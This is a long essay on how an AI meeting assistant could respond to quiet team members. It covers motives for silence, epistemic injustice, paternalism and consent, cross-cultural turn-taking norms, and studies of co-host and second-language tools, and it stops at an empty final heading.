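Even if an assistant gives all five members of the software team the same chance to speak, some won't take it. The tester spoke for two minutes and the developer for one, and either may have wanted to say no more than that. An assistant could use the same words to call on someone who is afraid to speak and someone who has finished, but these are different acts.

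### Why people stay quiet

*Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) classifies employee silence by people's reasons for withholding what they think. Acquiescent silence comes from resignation, when people have given up on making a difference. Defensive silence comes from fear. Prosocial silence protects someone else, such as a colleague who would get the blame. People who have nothing to add or who simply agree aren't withholding anything, so they fall outside this scheme, but an assistant that counts speaking minutes would still flag them.

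Later researchers divided the reasons for silence differently. In *Employee silence motives*, Brinsfield (2013) identified six, including doubt about one's ability to make the point and worry about damaging a relationship. Michael Knoll and his colleagues measured fear, resignation, concern for others and self-interest among 8,222 people in 33 countries.

Political theorists also describe silence as strategy and protest. In *Democracy and the Politics of Silence*, Brito Vieira argues that silence can be something people do, whereas theorists used to treat it mostly as a lack of speech. One of her examples is the Silent Parade of 1917, in which thousands of Black Americans marched silently through New York to protest against racist violence. In *Deliberate Silences*, Vincent Jungkunz recommends that people who usually talk a lot yield the floor to others.

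| Reason for silence | What the person may be thinking | Likely effect of a public "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to add | "The others have covered it." | A few wasted seconds, perhaps some embarrassment |
| Agreement | "Friday is fine." | The group learns of support it had only assumed |
| Resignation | "They've already decided." | Very little, unless the decision is still open |
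| Fear | "She'll hold it against me." | The person has to take the risk or give a false answer |
| Protecting others | "The designer will get the blame." | The person has to expose a colleague or lie |
| Strategy | "I'll tell her alone after lunch." | The plan fails |
| Protest | "I won't lend my name to this." | The protest gets an audience, or ends |

People often have several of these reasons at once, and they can be silent about one thing while talking about another. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between how much employees speak up and how much they hold back. Employees' belief that they could make a difference was more closely related to speaking up, while psychological safety, the belief that nobody will punish them for speaking up, was more closely related to holding back. So even if an assistant gets the designer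 to talk for six minutes instead of four, he may still leave out what worries him.

People notice a silence when they expected the person to speak. In *The Nature of Silence and its Democratic Possibilities* (Brito Vieira, Jung and colleagues, 2019), Theo Jung points out that most members of a parliament can sit through a debate without comment from anyone, while a party leader who says nothing on the same question may cause a controversy. Likewise, nobody expects the developer, a recent hire, to say much, so she can stay quiet without sending a message. If the assistant calls on her by name, everyone starts to expect an answer and will read meaning into her silence.

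### When the listeners are the problem

The philosopher Kristie Dotson focuses more on listeners. Her paper *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011) describes how audiences silence members of oppressed groups by failing, through ignorance, to give them the understanding that speakers depend on. An interview with her in The Feminist Wire quotes her definitions of two forms of this silencing. In testimonial quieting, the audience doesn't recognize the speaker as someone who knows anything. In testimonial smothering, the speaker limits her account to what the audience has shown it can understand.

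Suppose the developer is the only foreigner on the team. She reports the login fault but leaves out that she couldn't follow the rapid discussion in which the others dropped the phone tests. If she mentioned this, she expects they would conclude that her English is poor, but her point would be that the team made a decision without checking that everyone had understood it. If the assistant asks what she thinks, she will probably leave out the same thing, because the same people will hear her answer.

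Joly Chock and Matheson argue in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* that people who smother their testimony are themselves paternalistic, since they limit what their audience can find out without consulting it, and do so for its benefit. That may be true of someone who wants to spare her listeners a misunderstanding, but it doesn't fit a speaker who is mainly protecting herself.

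A request to speak can also be a burden. Berenstain (2016), in *Epistemic Exploitation*, uses that term for cases in which privileged people compel marginalized people to explain the oppression they face. The work is unpaid, tiring and often unacknowledged, and refusing has harmful consequences. In one of her examples, a white stranger touches the hair of Amina, a Black woman, who tells her not to. Amina's white companion then asks why she was so rude. Amina can either spend her evening explaining or decline and risk being seen as the stereotypical angry Black woman.

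Berenstain doesn't object to people explaining by choice, as long as they aren't doing it out of fear of what would happen if they refused. Some critics think she goes too far. In *Epistemic Entrapment*, Neal (2018) accepts that she has identified bad ways of asking but argues that her account creates barriers of its own. This worry is reasonable, since people who never dare to ask may stay ignorant.

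Even in the release meeting, which isn't about oppression, an assistant could easily ask the developer how "people who aren't fluent in English" will find the new error messages. *Epistemic Arguments For A Democratic Right to Silence* (Degerman and Bellazzi, 2024) discusses two Aboriginal public servants in Australia who were also expected to speak for a group. Whenever the word "Indigenous" came up at a weekly workshop, everyone looked at Jay, who learned to look back with a blank face. Bob said little at a staff forum because he suspected that his department would claim to have consulted the Aboriginal community when it had only consulted him. Other scholars see the two as victims of silencing. Degerman and Bellazzi see them as people who refused to be used, which fits better with what Jay and Bob said about themselves. An assistant would avoid the problem by asking the developer about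 her test results, not her background.

### Is a public question paternalistic?

People who dislike such questions often call them paternalistic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that X acts paternalistically toward Y by doing Z when three conditions hold:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does so without Y's consent.
3. X does so only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

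Suppose the assistant asks the developer in front of everyone, "What do you think?" Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest, and it is hard to apply here. The developer can still answer "nothing to add", so she isn't forced to give an opinion, but she can no longer stay quiet without anyone noticing.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as something that changes how people encounter a choice without forbidding any option or significantly changing the incentives. A private message that the developer can ignore is roughly a nudge. The public question goes further because her manager would see her decline to answer, which makes it harder for her to stay silent. Under the broader definition in *Internal and External Paternalism*, interfering with a person's decision-making is enough to meet the first condition, and the public question clearly interferes with hers.

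The second condition holds unless the developer has agreed to be called on. Dworkin distinguishes acting without consent from acting against someone's wishes, so the condition can hold even if she never objected. The manager can't consent for her either. If she asked the assistant before the meeting to bring her in when the others left her no chance to speak, the condition isn't met, and the question isn't paternalistic even though it is public.

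The third condition depends on why the assistant asks, and several people may have influenced that. A designer at the AI company may have wanted shy users to gain confidence, the employer to hear about faults, and the manager to look fair. Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strict when motives are mixed. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, takes such cases as a reason not to treat paternalism as a property of actions. In practice, it is more useful to consider the possible reasons one at a time, because each faces a different objection.

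### Her own good, the group's benefit and fairness

If the assistant asks the developer to speak because people who speak up get promoted, and so speaking would be good for her, this is paternalism in the full sense. The usual objection is that she is the better judge of what is good for her. She knows how her manager takes bad news and whether she would rather put the point in writing.

The best reply is what Joel Feinberg called soft paternalism. When people aren't acting fully voluntarily, others may give them information or point out a mistake, but must then respect what they choose. John Stuart Mill's example was a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does. If the developer is quiet because she assumes the manager already knows about the login fault, the assistant may tell her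 that the fault isn't in the notes, but it must not keep pressing her once she knows.

If the assistant asks because the team needs the information, it isn't asking for the sake of her welfare. This is closer to conscription than to paternalism, so the argument that she is the best judge of her own interests doesn't address it. The objection is that she takes the risk for everyone else's benefit.

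An employer can reply that it pays her partly to report faults, and that customers will be locked out if she doesn't. Degerman and Bellazzi accept such limits on the right to silence even in public life, where they think nobody has a right to stay silent about a fire in a cinema. But her duty to report covers what she knows about the login page and hardly extends to her opinion of the manager's plan. An employer that demands such reports should also protect the people who make them. It rarely needs to single anyone out, because the assistant can ask the whole team whether anyone knows of a fault.

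The third reason is fairness. The others have spoken, so the developer has a claim to be heard too. But if she has to speak, that claim has become a duty. An assistant that calls only on quiet people also makes a demand of junior members that it doesn't make of the manager. It is fairer to address whatever is stopping someone from speaking. If the senior engineer has interrupted the designer three times, the assistant can ask the engineer to let him finish. This isn't paternalistic, because it interferes with the engineer for someone else's sake, and the designer still decides how much to say.

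### Is fearful silence a choice?

Someone who wants the assistant to be bolder can reply that the developer never chose to be silent. If she is quiet because her manager might punish her, leaving her alone gives in to the threat instead of respecting her autonomy. The political theorist Sean Gray cites a short story by Albert Camus in which workers return after a failed strike and say nothing to their boss. The boss thinks they are sulking, but they have no message for him, because they had to accept his terms or lose their jobs.

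Gray, writing in the exchange with Brito Vieira and colleagues, also draws an opposing lesson from the story, that an audience can't reliably tell a chosen silence from an imposed one. Van Dyne and colleagues likewise argued that observers misjudge people's reasons for silence more often than their reasons for speaking, because silence gives them less evidence. In *Interpreting silence and voice in the workplace* (2003), a team of Black and White women describe struggling with this among themselves. The Black women wondered whether their White colleagues would stay silent yet again, and the White women wondered whether the Black women could trust that silence is sometimes a strategy.

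Both replies are correct, and soft paternalism suggests resolving the uncertainty. But the comparison with the bridge fails if the assistant tries to do this in public, because questioning a frightened employee in front of her boss puts her in more danger, while stopping the man doesn't weaken the bridge. Asking her publicly doesn't resolve the uncertainty either, since she would say "I'm fine with Friday" whether she agreed or was afraid.

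A private question is safer and more informative, but it won't detect every imposed silence. Gray cites Martha Nussbaum's example of a woman who has learned from childhood never to question men. She might sincerely answer that she has nothing to add, and so might someone whose culture taught them to leave the talking to their elders.

Degerman and Bellazzi derive two duties from this uncertainty. People shouldn't press someone publicly to break a silence, and they shouldn't impose an interpretation on it without good evidence. The second duty applies to an assistant that takes notes. It may be accurate to record that nobody raised an objection, but writing "everyone agreed" would attribute a view to the developer that they never expressed. *Moral Responsibility, Culpable Ignorance and Suppressed Disagreement* observes that we may normally take silence as assent, but people who keep their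 disagreement to themselves may know something that would have saved us from a mistake.

*Facilitating Silence* (Stasiak, Curato and colleagues, 2026) recommends that facilitators of citizens' assemblies work out what an unexpected silence means with the people who are silent. It also recommends that they sometimes ask for silence, to slow a discussion down or make participation more equal. An assistant could propose a minute of silence before the team closes the Friday item. The developer would then have time to put a sentence together in her second language without anyone looking at her.

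### An assistant that asked first

Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, built an assistant that privately asks quiet people how the meeting is going before it does anything on their behalf. They began with individual design sessions with nine people who had experience of video meetings. Each participant spent about half an hour designing a "virtual co-host" to make it easier for everyone to take part, then sketched and presented the result. All of them wanted people to keep some control over what the co-host did. One proposed that it should notice a possible problem, check with the people affected and only then act, which became the method in the title. Participants also wanted criticism to stay private, and one predicted that a public display of speaking times would make talkative people count the seconds.

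The prototype followed fixed rules and ran on Discord, a chat and video service, where it measured how long each person spoke. Between 8 and 15 minutes into a half-hour meeting, it privately messaged everyone with below-average speaking time. It asked whether they had felt able to express themselves and contradict others, whether the behavior of members other than the host had inhibited them, and whether they had any feedback it could pass on to the host anonymously. If someone reported a problem, the co-host sent the host advice and a chart of speaking times. If the problem was other members' behavior, it also messaged the person who had talked most.

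The researchers tested the co-host in a study with 68 students in the United States, in 12 groups of four to seven. Each group had to agree on how to rank 15 items for survival in a lifeboat, and the researchers picked a host at random to lead the discussion. Seven groups, with 40 people in all, had the co-host, and the other five didn't. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed 18 of the people who had interacted with it.

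All but one of the quiet members interviewed preferred an assistant that asks first over one that steps in by itself. Many worried that it would misread them, so the interviewers told them to imagine that it could read their state of mind perfectly. They still wanted it to ask, because they wanted to decide for themselves. Better emotion detection, which the European Union bans at work, would therefore not remove their objection.

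Of the 17 people who received the questions, 14 answered at least one, 11 answered the first two and 7 answered all three. Six of those seven had no feedback for the host, and the seventh sent praise. Four of the 17 found the co-host distracting, and one worried that a negative answer would make it talk more. Houtti and colleagues recommend yes-or-no questions, which seems right for people who are also trying to follow a meeting.

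Groups with the co-host rated their meetings better on two of four measures, status effects and communication. Lower scores are better on both. Status effects averaged 6.05 with the co-host and 7.83 without it, and communication averaged 6.18 with it and 8.45 without it. Ratings of discussion quality and teamwork hardly differed.

The co-host's advice probably doesn't explain the better ratings, because most people in those groups never received any, and the results were much the same when the researchers left out the groups where the co-host had intervened. The researchers suspect a placebo effect, in which the co-host's presence or questions made people think better of the meeting. The study also had only 12 groups, not all randomly assigned, so a few unusually friendly groups could have raised the ratings. A company that judged its assistant by satisfaction surveys might therefore keep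 one that has no effect on its meetings.

The co-host sent warnings about participation in only two of the first five groups that used it, and in one of those only because a participant had entered the wrong answer. The researchers therefore ran two more groups in which they sent the warnings themselves, regardless of what the quiet members had said. Hosts and heavy talkers mostly explained the warnings away. One host did 68.7% of the talking and finished the meeting in about 13 minutes, compared with a median of 28. This host said that a quiet member would have spoken up if they had had something to say. A heavy talker said they had been fair to everyone, while a quiet member was frustrated that people left so little time for discussion. The other two heavy talkers never noticed the warnings sent to them.

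The hosts weren't always wrong. One quiet member had spoken for ten seconds in more than eight minutes and told the interviewers, "I did not need to add my voice." The host of that meeting believed that everyone had felt included. This was apparently true of the quiet member, but the host had no way of knowing it. The frustrated member and the contented one both counted as people who spoke too little. (More equal airtime doesn't always please the people it is meant to help, and junior members can even be less satisfied with it.)

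Houtti and colleagues think the warnings failed because software exerts less social pressure than a colleague does. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Four hosts received warnings, and only one of those warnings is known to have come from a real complaint. The heavy talker who claimed to have been fair dismissed that one, but the other three hosts may have been right to dismiss theirs. In *Designing AI agents to improve virtual meeting inclusion*, Houtti (2025) reports that a later version, which used induced hypocrisy, did affect behavior in a field trial. In this technique, people first endorse a standard and then have to recall how they have fallen short of it.

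Participants were comfortable with the host seeing everyone's exact speaking time, even though the host had been chosen by chance. Several thought a host has a special mandate to make room for others. One host said the chart felt like a way to care for people when only the host saw it, but would feel like performance monitoring if everyone did. One quiet member warned that a boss who disliked you could use the figures against you. The student hosts had no such power, so the study doesn't show whether employees would be as honest about a meeting run by their own manager.

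### What consent would require

The quiet students wanted the assistant to ask first, but consent is real only if the assistant asks privately, the person is free to decline, and nobody reports a refusal.

Privacy also has to cover what happens after someone answers. The co-host's question was private, but if someone reported a problem, the host received a warning and a chart that showed the quietest members' names in the largest type. In a team of five, the manager would quickly guess who had complained. The employer may also be able to read the log of private messages. If the assistant questions only quiet people, a colleague who notices a question on the developer's screen learns that the assistant has singled her out. Sending all five the same question at the same time would prevent that.

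The developer is free to decline only if she can ignore the question. The co-host met this condition, since it did nothing further if a quiet member didn't reply. An assistant should ask only once about each topic, because a second request is pressure. But the co-host didn't tell people what would follow from their answers. It told only those who reported a problem that it would intervene. People can't consent to something nobody has described to them. A better message would be, "Would you like me to invite you by name to comment on the Friday date? You can ignore this." If the developer says yes, she should be able to change her mind before her turn.

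A refusal is hard to keep secret. If three of the five say yes and the assistant calls on all three, the manager can work out who the other two are. If it calls on only one of the willing members for each item, she can't tell whether the rest declined or were not chosen. It shouldn't publish totals either, because in such a small team, knowing that one person declined is almost enough to identify them.

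Even then, pressure at work can make consent less than free, which is why European regulators rarely accept it from employees. By Berenstain's standard, the developer has a real choice only if she can say no without fearing the consequences. Keeping her refusal unreported comes close to meeting that standard, since her manager can't punish her for a refusal the manager doesn't know about.

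## Cultural and personal norms about speaking

A developer may want to speak, have nothing to fear from her manager, and still not get a turn. In an open discussion, whoever starts first usually gets the next turn, and people differ in how quickly they start. They also differ in how they interpret a pause and in whether they think a junior member should start at all. These differences come partly from the culture a person grew up in, and partly from temperament, disability or working in a second language.

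### The race for the next turn

Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, recorded everyday conversations in ten languages, some spoken only in small traditional communities, and timed the answers to yes-or-no questions. The average gap between question and answer was about a fifth of a second, and each language's average was within roughly a quarter of a second of that. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469, according to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. At least for questions of this kind, Japan's reputation for silence is a poor reason for an assistant to give Japanese speakers extra time.

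Anthropologists had described much larger differences. Stivers and colleagues think that people are so sensitive to tempo that a slightly slower partner seems to be following different rules. Later studies have widened the range somewhat. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, left an average of 750 milliseconds between question and answer, based on only 62 questions. A study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap between turns of 59 milliseconds.

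A quarter of a second matters because, if the current speaker hasn't picked anyone, the first person to start gets the turn. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson described this rule in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974). In the recordings reviewed in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, between 70% and 82% of changes of speaker took less than half a second.

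Nobody can think of a sentence that fast. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* reports that finding a word and preparing to say it takes more than 600 milliseconds, and that a whole sentence takes well over a second. People keep up by planning their reply while the other person is still talking. This is hard even in a first language, and the developer has to do it while following rapid English.

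A slight delay in starting to speak reduces a person's share of turns more in a group than in a pair, even if nobody interrupts them or thinks badly of them. Suppose all five members want every open turn, and the other four start after 0.2 seconds on average while the developer starts after 0.45. Suppose also that everyone's starting times vary independently around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds. Against one colleague, she would start first about 24% of the time. Against all four, she would start first about 5% of the time, compared with an even share of 20%.

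Groups also differ in how well they tolerate two people talking at once. *Turn‐Taking and Vocal Coordination in Mother–Child Mixed‐Hearing Dyads* cites ethnographic reports that Italian speakers tolerate it better than English speakers. An assistant that counted every overlap as an interruption would therefore report some friendly conversations as hostile. When a senior engineer talks over a designer, the assistant needs to check whether the designer got to finish his point.

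### What silence and talk mean

*To Give up on Words*, by the anthropologist Keith Basso (1970), describes several situations in which Western Apache people in Arizona choose not to speak. Strangers who meet may say nothing to each other for some time. Parents whose child has come home from boarding school wait for the child to talk first, because they don't yet know how school has changed the child. People also keep quiet with mourners, with someone who is drunk or enraged, and with a patient during a healing ceremony.

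In Basso's view, as summarized in *Amerindian Silence*, people in all these situations stay silent when they find their relationship with the other person ambiguous or unpredictable, and talk once it becomes clearer. A new job is full of such relationships. If the developer had grown up with a similar norm, saying little in her first weeks would be good manners, while an American colleague might expect her to talk more because nobody knows her yet. But Basso studied one community in the 1960s, and his account doesn't cover how a particular Apache software developer behaves at work today.

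Many Western educators assume that talking helps people think. Kim (2002), in *We Talk, Therefore We Think?*, opens with a professor who made speaking up part of the grade to encourage his Asian students. To test this assumption, Kim gave 75 Stanford students 20 visual reasoning puzzles. Some worked as they liked and others had to think aloud. East Asian American students solved an average of 12.35 puzzles when working as they liked and 9.24 when thinking aloud. European American students showed no real difference (9.35 and 9.76).

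Language ability can't explain the result, because all the students were native English speakers. Stage fright is also unlikely to explain it, because they worked alone in a room and the East Asian American students didn't report more nervousness when thinking aloud. In a second experiment, with 45 students in Los Angeles, thinking aloud again lowered the East Asian Americans' scores, from 5.27 to 4.45 out of 10, but this time it raised the European Americans' scores. A third experiment suggested that the East Asian American students relied less on inner speech, so that talking gave them an extra task, while the European Americans mostly said aloud what they were already saying in their heads.

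Solving puzzles alone is very different from discussing a release date, and both groups were small and came from selective universities. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that "let's think out loud" is a neutral way to begin. Some members may contribute more if they can work out their view before reporting it.

### Deference and being denied a voice

Power distance is the degree to which people accept unequal power as proper. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede popularized the idea in *Culture's Consequences* (1980), using surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries. If junior staff in some places think it right for the boss to decide alone, they may mind less when she does.

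*Culture and Procedural Justice* (Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues, 2001) reports four studies that tested this. In the first two, business students imagined working at a company going through big changes. Some read that their new manager repeatedly consulted employees before deciding. Others read that the manager decided without consulting employees and announced the result. The students then rated how committed they would feel to the company.

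| Students from | No consultation | Consultation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 |
| China (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 |
| United States (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 |
| Mexico (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 |

Being denied a voice lowered commitment in every country studied, but less in China and Mexico. Consultation did no harm in either country, which should ease worries that asking juniors for their views will offend them. However, the manager in these stories invited the comments, so the studies don't show how people would react if a junior colleague or a piece of software challenged the manager unasked.

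The students also interpreted the stories differently. When asked how much the manager who consulted nobody was trying to involve them in decisions, American students gave an average rating of 1.60 out of 5, while Chinese students gave 2.90. One team member may therefore feel shut out of a meeting that another finds normal.

Personal beliefs explained the pattern better than nationality did. When Brockner and colleagues took account of how much power distance each student accepted, the difference between countries was no longer significant. They found the same pattern within a single company in southern China. Employees who felt they had a say were more committed to the company and more satisfied with their jobs if they accepted less power distance, but having a say made almost no difference to either among those who accepted more. These effects accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variation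 in people's responses, so they are a poor basis for guessing how much the developer wants to be consulted.

### Norms that collide in one team

Norms cause the most trouble when teammates follow different ones. For *Managing Multicultural Teams*, Brett, Behfar and Kern (2006) interviewed managers and members of such teams around the world and found four common sources of difficulty.

One cultural difference is how directly people speak. An American manager in Japan found serious flaws in a customer-data system and pointed them out in an email to her American boss and her Japanese colleagues. Her boss was grateful, but her colleagues were embarrassed, told her less from then on, and moved her office into a storage room. Brett and colleagues think she would have done better to ask what would happen if a certain part of the system failed, even though she already knew the answer.

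Listeners can also mistake indirect speech for ignorance. A manager of Mexican heritage at a bank phrased his views as questions out of respect, and his American colleagues concluded that he didn't know what he was talking about. The developer might likewise ask, "What happens if a customer logs in from an older phone?" when she has already seen the login page fail. If an assistant recorded this as an open question, it would misreport her warning as a request for information. It could instead ask her privately whether she has seen the fault.

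Fluency also causes difficulty because colleagues often mistake it for competence. An American assessing the Japanese market dismissed the Japanese consultants as unintelligent because their English was weaker than his, although they knew the market and he didn't. Attitudes to hierarchy clash too. American negotiators who were having trouble getting information from their Korean counterparts complained to the Koreans' superiors and nearly lost the deal. Lastly, people disagree about when a decision is final. In another negotiation, the Americans thought they had settled three points on the first day, but the Koreans wanted to discuss them again on the second. An assistant that marks an item "decided" as soon as the conversation moves on treats decisions as final in the way the Americans did.

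Brett and colleagues describe four remedies. They prefer adaptation, in which members openly name the difference and work around it themselves. A structural intervention changes how the team is organized. One manager noticed that everybody else stopped contributing when he began to speak, so he hired a consultant to run the meetings. People took part because the consultant had no power over them. Another manager learned that her female Japanese consultants wouldn't speak in a large group or in front of their male superior, so she split the team into small groups with changing members. In a managerial intervention, someone senior sets the rules or settles the dispute. The manager of a software team told members with strong accents that she had chosen them for their expertise, not their English. The last resort is exit, in which somebody leaves the team.

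These are stories from interviews, so they don't show how often each remedy works. Culture also isn't always the best explanation. In one software project, the Indian members were slow to report setbacks, and Brett and colleagues attributed this to cultural differences. But people from any country also report delays late when they fear being blamed for them.

A group assistant could do part of the hired consultant's job if members believed it had no power over them, which is doubtful when it keeps a record their manager can read. It can't replace the manager who said that expertise mattered more than accent, because members took the statement seriously coming from their boss.

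### Differences between individuals

The tester and the designer may come from the same town and still need different things from a meeting. An introvert may prefer to talk less, while someone with social anxiety may badly want to speak but fear being judged. Both stay quiet, but only the anxious person is likely to be relieved to type instead. Treatment for social anxiety often involves facing feared situations step by step, so typing every time may not help in the long run. The person should decide whether to type or speak, perhaps with a therapist, and an assistant shouldn't set them exercises.

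The manager's temperament matters too. *Reversing the Extraverted Leadership Advantage* (Adam Grant, Francesca Gino and David Hofmann, 2011) found that pizza stores with extraverted leaders were more profitable when employees were passive but less profitable when employees took the initiative, apparently because these leaders were less receptive to suggestions. Encouraging the developer to speak may achieve little if the manager doesn't listen.

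Autism researchers increasingly see some failed conversations as a mismatch between two styles. Simon Wehrle and colleagues found in *Turn-Timing in Conversations Between Autistic Adults* (2023) that pairs of autistic adults left more long gaps early in a conversation but later settled into much the same timing as other pairs. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. A larger study by Crompton's team in 2025 found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain. Autistic people seem to convey information about as well as anyone else, but it is less certain that mixed groups do worse.

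Hearing loss makes it physically harder to get a turn to speak. Someone who reads lips has to find the new speaker before they can follow, and overlapping talk is hard to separate. Live captions usually appear a second or more after the words, by which time another colleague has probably begun to answer. A rule that one person speaks at a time would help a member with hearing loss more than an invitation to say more. The rule might bore colleagues who enjoy lively overlap, but that matters less than a member missing much of the meeting.

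An assistant shouldn't try to diagnose from a transcript why someone participates the way they do. Slow answers could come from autism, deafness, speaking a second language or poor sleep. The assistant can ask everyone what would help them take part, without requiring anyone to give a reason.

### Tools for second-language speakers

Researchers have tested more tools for second-language speakers than for the other groups. In *Improving Non-Native Speakers' Participation with an Automatic Agent in Multilingual Groups*, Li, Yamashita and colleagues (2022) formed groups of one non-native and two native speakers of English. In some groups, software automatically opened the floor to the non-native speaker after the native speakers had taken a set number of turns in a row. In others, it did so when the non-native speaker asked. The rest had no such help.

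*Should a Bot Interrupt Native English Speakers?* reports that the automatic version raised the non-native speakers' share of all words from 12% to 17%, and describes this as a small gain. An even share would be 33%, about twice as much. But the developer needs only a few words to report the login fault, so an opening at the right moment could help her more than one would expect from the percentage.

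A chance to speak doesn't help someone who can't find the words. In *AI-Based Speaking Assistant*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore built a tool that turned half-formed ideas into suggestions for what to say. It helped people organize their speech but didn't reduce their anxiety or workload. Some became more anxious because using it caused awkward pauses while their partner waited.

*Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication* (Qin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the next version of the tool, which told the partner what was happening. The study paired 25 native Chinese speakers with 25 native English speakers. The Chinese speaker described in English where objects were on a screen, and the partner had to arrange them. They did this once with the tool and once without. With the tool, the Chinese speaker could say or type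 something in Chinese and get an English translation, while the partner saw a message asking them to be patient and could reply with an emoji or a short note.

On seven-point scales, confidence in speaking rose from 4.54 to 5.64 and workload fell from 4.29 to 3.63. Anxiety about the interaction fell from 5.00 to 4.33, which could be chance, although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding. The drop was statistically significant only among the six people who rated their English below average, a group too small to rely on. The analysis also treated each person's two scores as coming from different people, which may have hidden a real effect. Speakers rated the tool least useful for making communication smoother and reducing awkward pauses.

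The message worked among strangers with nothing at stake. In the software team, it would tell the manager each time the developer had trouble with English. Qin and colleagues cite earlier research in which native speakers overestimated their partners' English and attributed their silence to shyness, so telling colleagues about the difficulty can correct that mistake. But it can also reinforce the belief that weak English means weak work, so the developer should decide whether others see the message. *LINC* (2025) describes a system for multilingual meetings that avoids singling anyone out by letting every member use the language they prefer.

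### Does equal participation impose one culture's norm?

With norms this varied, an assistant that encourages everyone to take part equally may be spreading one culture's idea of a good meeting. The argument runs as follows:

1. Cultures differ over who should speak, when and how openly.
2. An assistant that promotes equal participation holds everyone to one culture's answer, roughly that of educated, English-speaking North Americans.
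3. No reason that members of the other cultures could accept shows this answer to be better.
4. It is wrong to hold people to a norm that they don't share without giving them a reason they could accept.
5. An assistant therefore shouldn't promote equal participation among people from different cultures.

The first premise is true, but many of the measured differences are small, and some habits seem to vary little. For example, Mahmoodi and colleagues found a bias toward equal weighting in three countries.

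The second premise holds for an assistant that evens out speaking time or urges everyone to object openly, but not for one that makes sure each person can get a point to the group, whether aloud, in writing or through a colleague.

The strongest objection to the argument is to its third premise. Customers with older phones will be locked out whatever the team's culture, and everyone on the team has a reason to want to know that. The American manager's Japanese colleagues had the same interest in a working system as she did, but they objected to how she raised the problem. So there is a reason nearly anyone could accept for getting the information to the group, but no such reason for insisting that people deliver it in public.

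The fourth premise also counts against leaving the meeting alone. If no one intervenes, the team follows the norm of whoever starts talking first, and nobody gave the developer a reason for that norm either.

Critics of the argument also point out that country averages are a poor guide to any one person. *Voice or Consistency* notes that people vary in power distance within countries as well as between them. Someone who moved abroad to work in a second language may be quite unlike the average person in their home country. This is a strong objection to an assistant that adjusts its behavior to members' nationality. A defender can answer that the argument doesn't need averages. If the developer thinks it rude to contradict a manager in public, pushing her to do so imposes a norm on her, even if she is the only person in her country who feels that way.

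Another reply is that norms of deference serve those at the top, who often also explain what "our culture" requires. Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that discussions of a group's customs should include its less powerful members, especially young women, because the leaders don't speak for them. A defender of deference can say that it sometimes comes with duties for the senior person, such as consulting juniors before the meeting so that no one loses face. Norms of speaking up also favor some people, namely those who are confident and fluent in English. Both points are fair, but they don't justify a manager saying "people here prefer me to decide" without having asked them. The assistant should learn a member's norms from that member.

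The hardest objection to answer is that some people want only what they can get. *Sour Grapes* (Jon Elster, 1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Perhaps the Chinese students minded less about having no voice because they had never expected one. If so, their milder reaction is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair.

Yet everyone's wishes adapt to their circumstances, including those of an American who has learned that talking gets people promoted. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against assuming that people who accept a bad arrangement have lost their sense of what they deserve. Often they have chosen the best option available. An assistant can't tell these cases apart by asking once, but the team can offer better options and see what people choose. If the developer can send written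 points for two months and sees colleagues act on them, whether she uses that option will be better evidence of her wishes than her answer in her first week.

### Norms built into the assistant

Theaassistant's design also favors some speaking habits over others. Many voice systems detect that someone has finished speaking by waiting for a fixed length of silence. OpenAI's 2025 documentation for its real-time voice interface gives a default of half a second, which developers can change. That is well above the typical gap between speakers, but a person searching for a word in a second language will often pause for longer mid-sentence.

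Language models also learn ideas of politeness from their training text. *We Politely Insist* (2025), by Nikta Gohari Sadr and colleagues, tested five models on taarof, the Persian custom of ritual courtesy and deference. For example, an Iranian taxi driver may decline the fare and expect the passenger to insist on paying. In situations that called for taarof, the models were 40 to 48 points less accurate than native speakers. Many of their replies were polite by standard measures but broke the rules of taarof. The models did better when the researchers wrote to them in Persian, and further training improved their scores substantially.

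Taarof, the Iranian etiquette in which people often decline an offer before accepting it, is a problem for the rule that an assistant should ask only once whether someone wants to speak. A member who declines may mean it or may be politely waiting for a second invitation. If the assistant says "you can still send me a point at any time before we close this item", the member can contribute later or stay silent without being asked again.

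Help with wording can also weaken a person's own style. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort and moved the Indian participants' writing toward American styles. If an assistant rewrote the developer's careful question as a blunt objection, she might be on record as having been rude to her manager. The assistant should show her the wording and wait for her approval.

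### Arrangements for the developer

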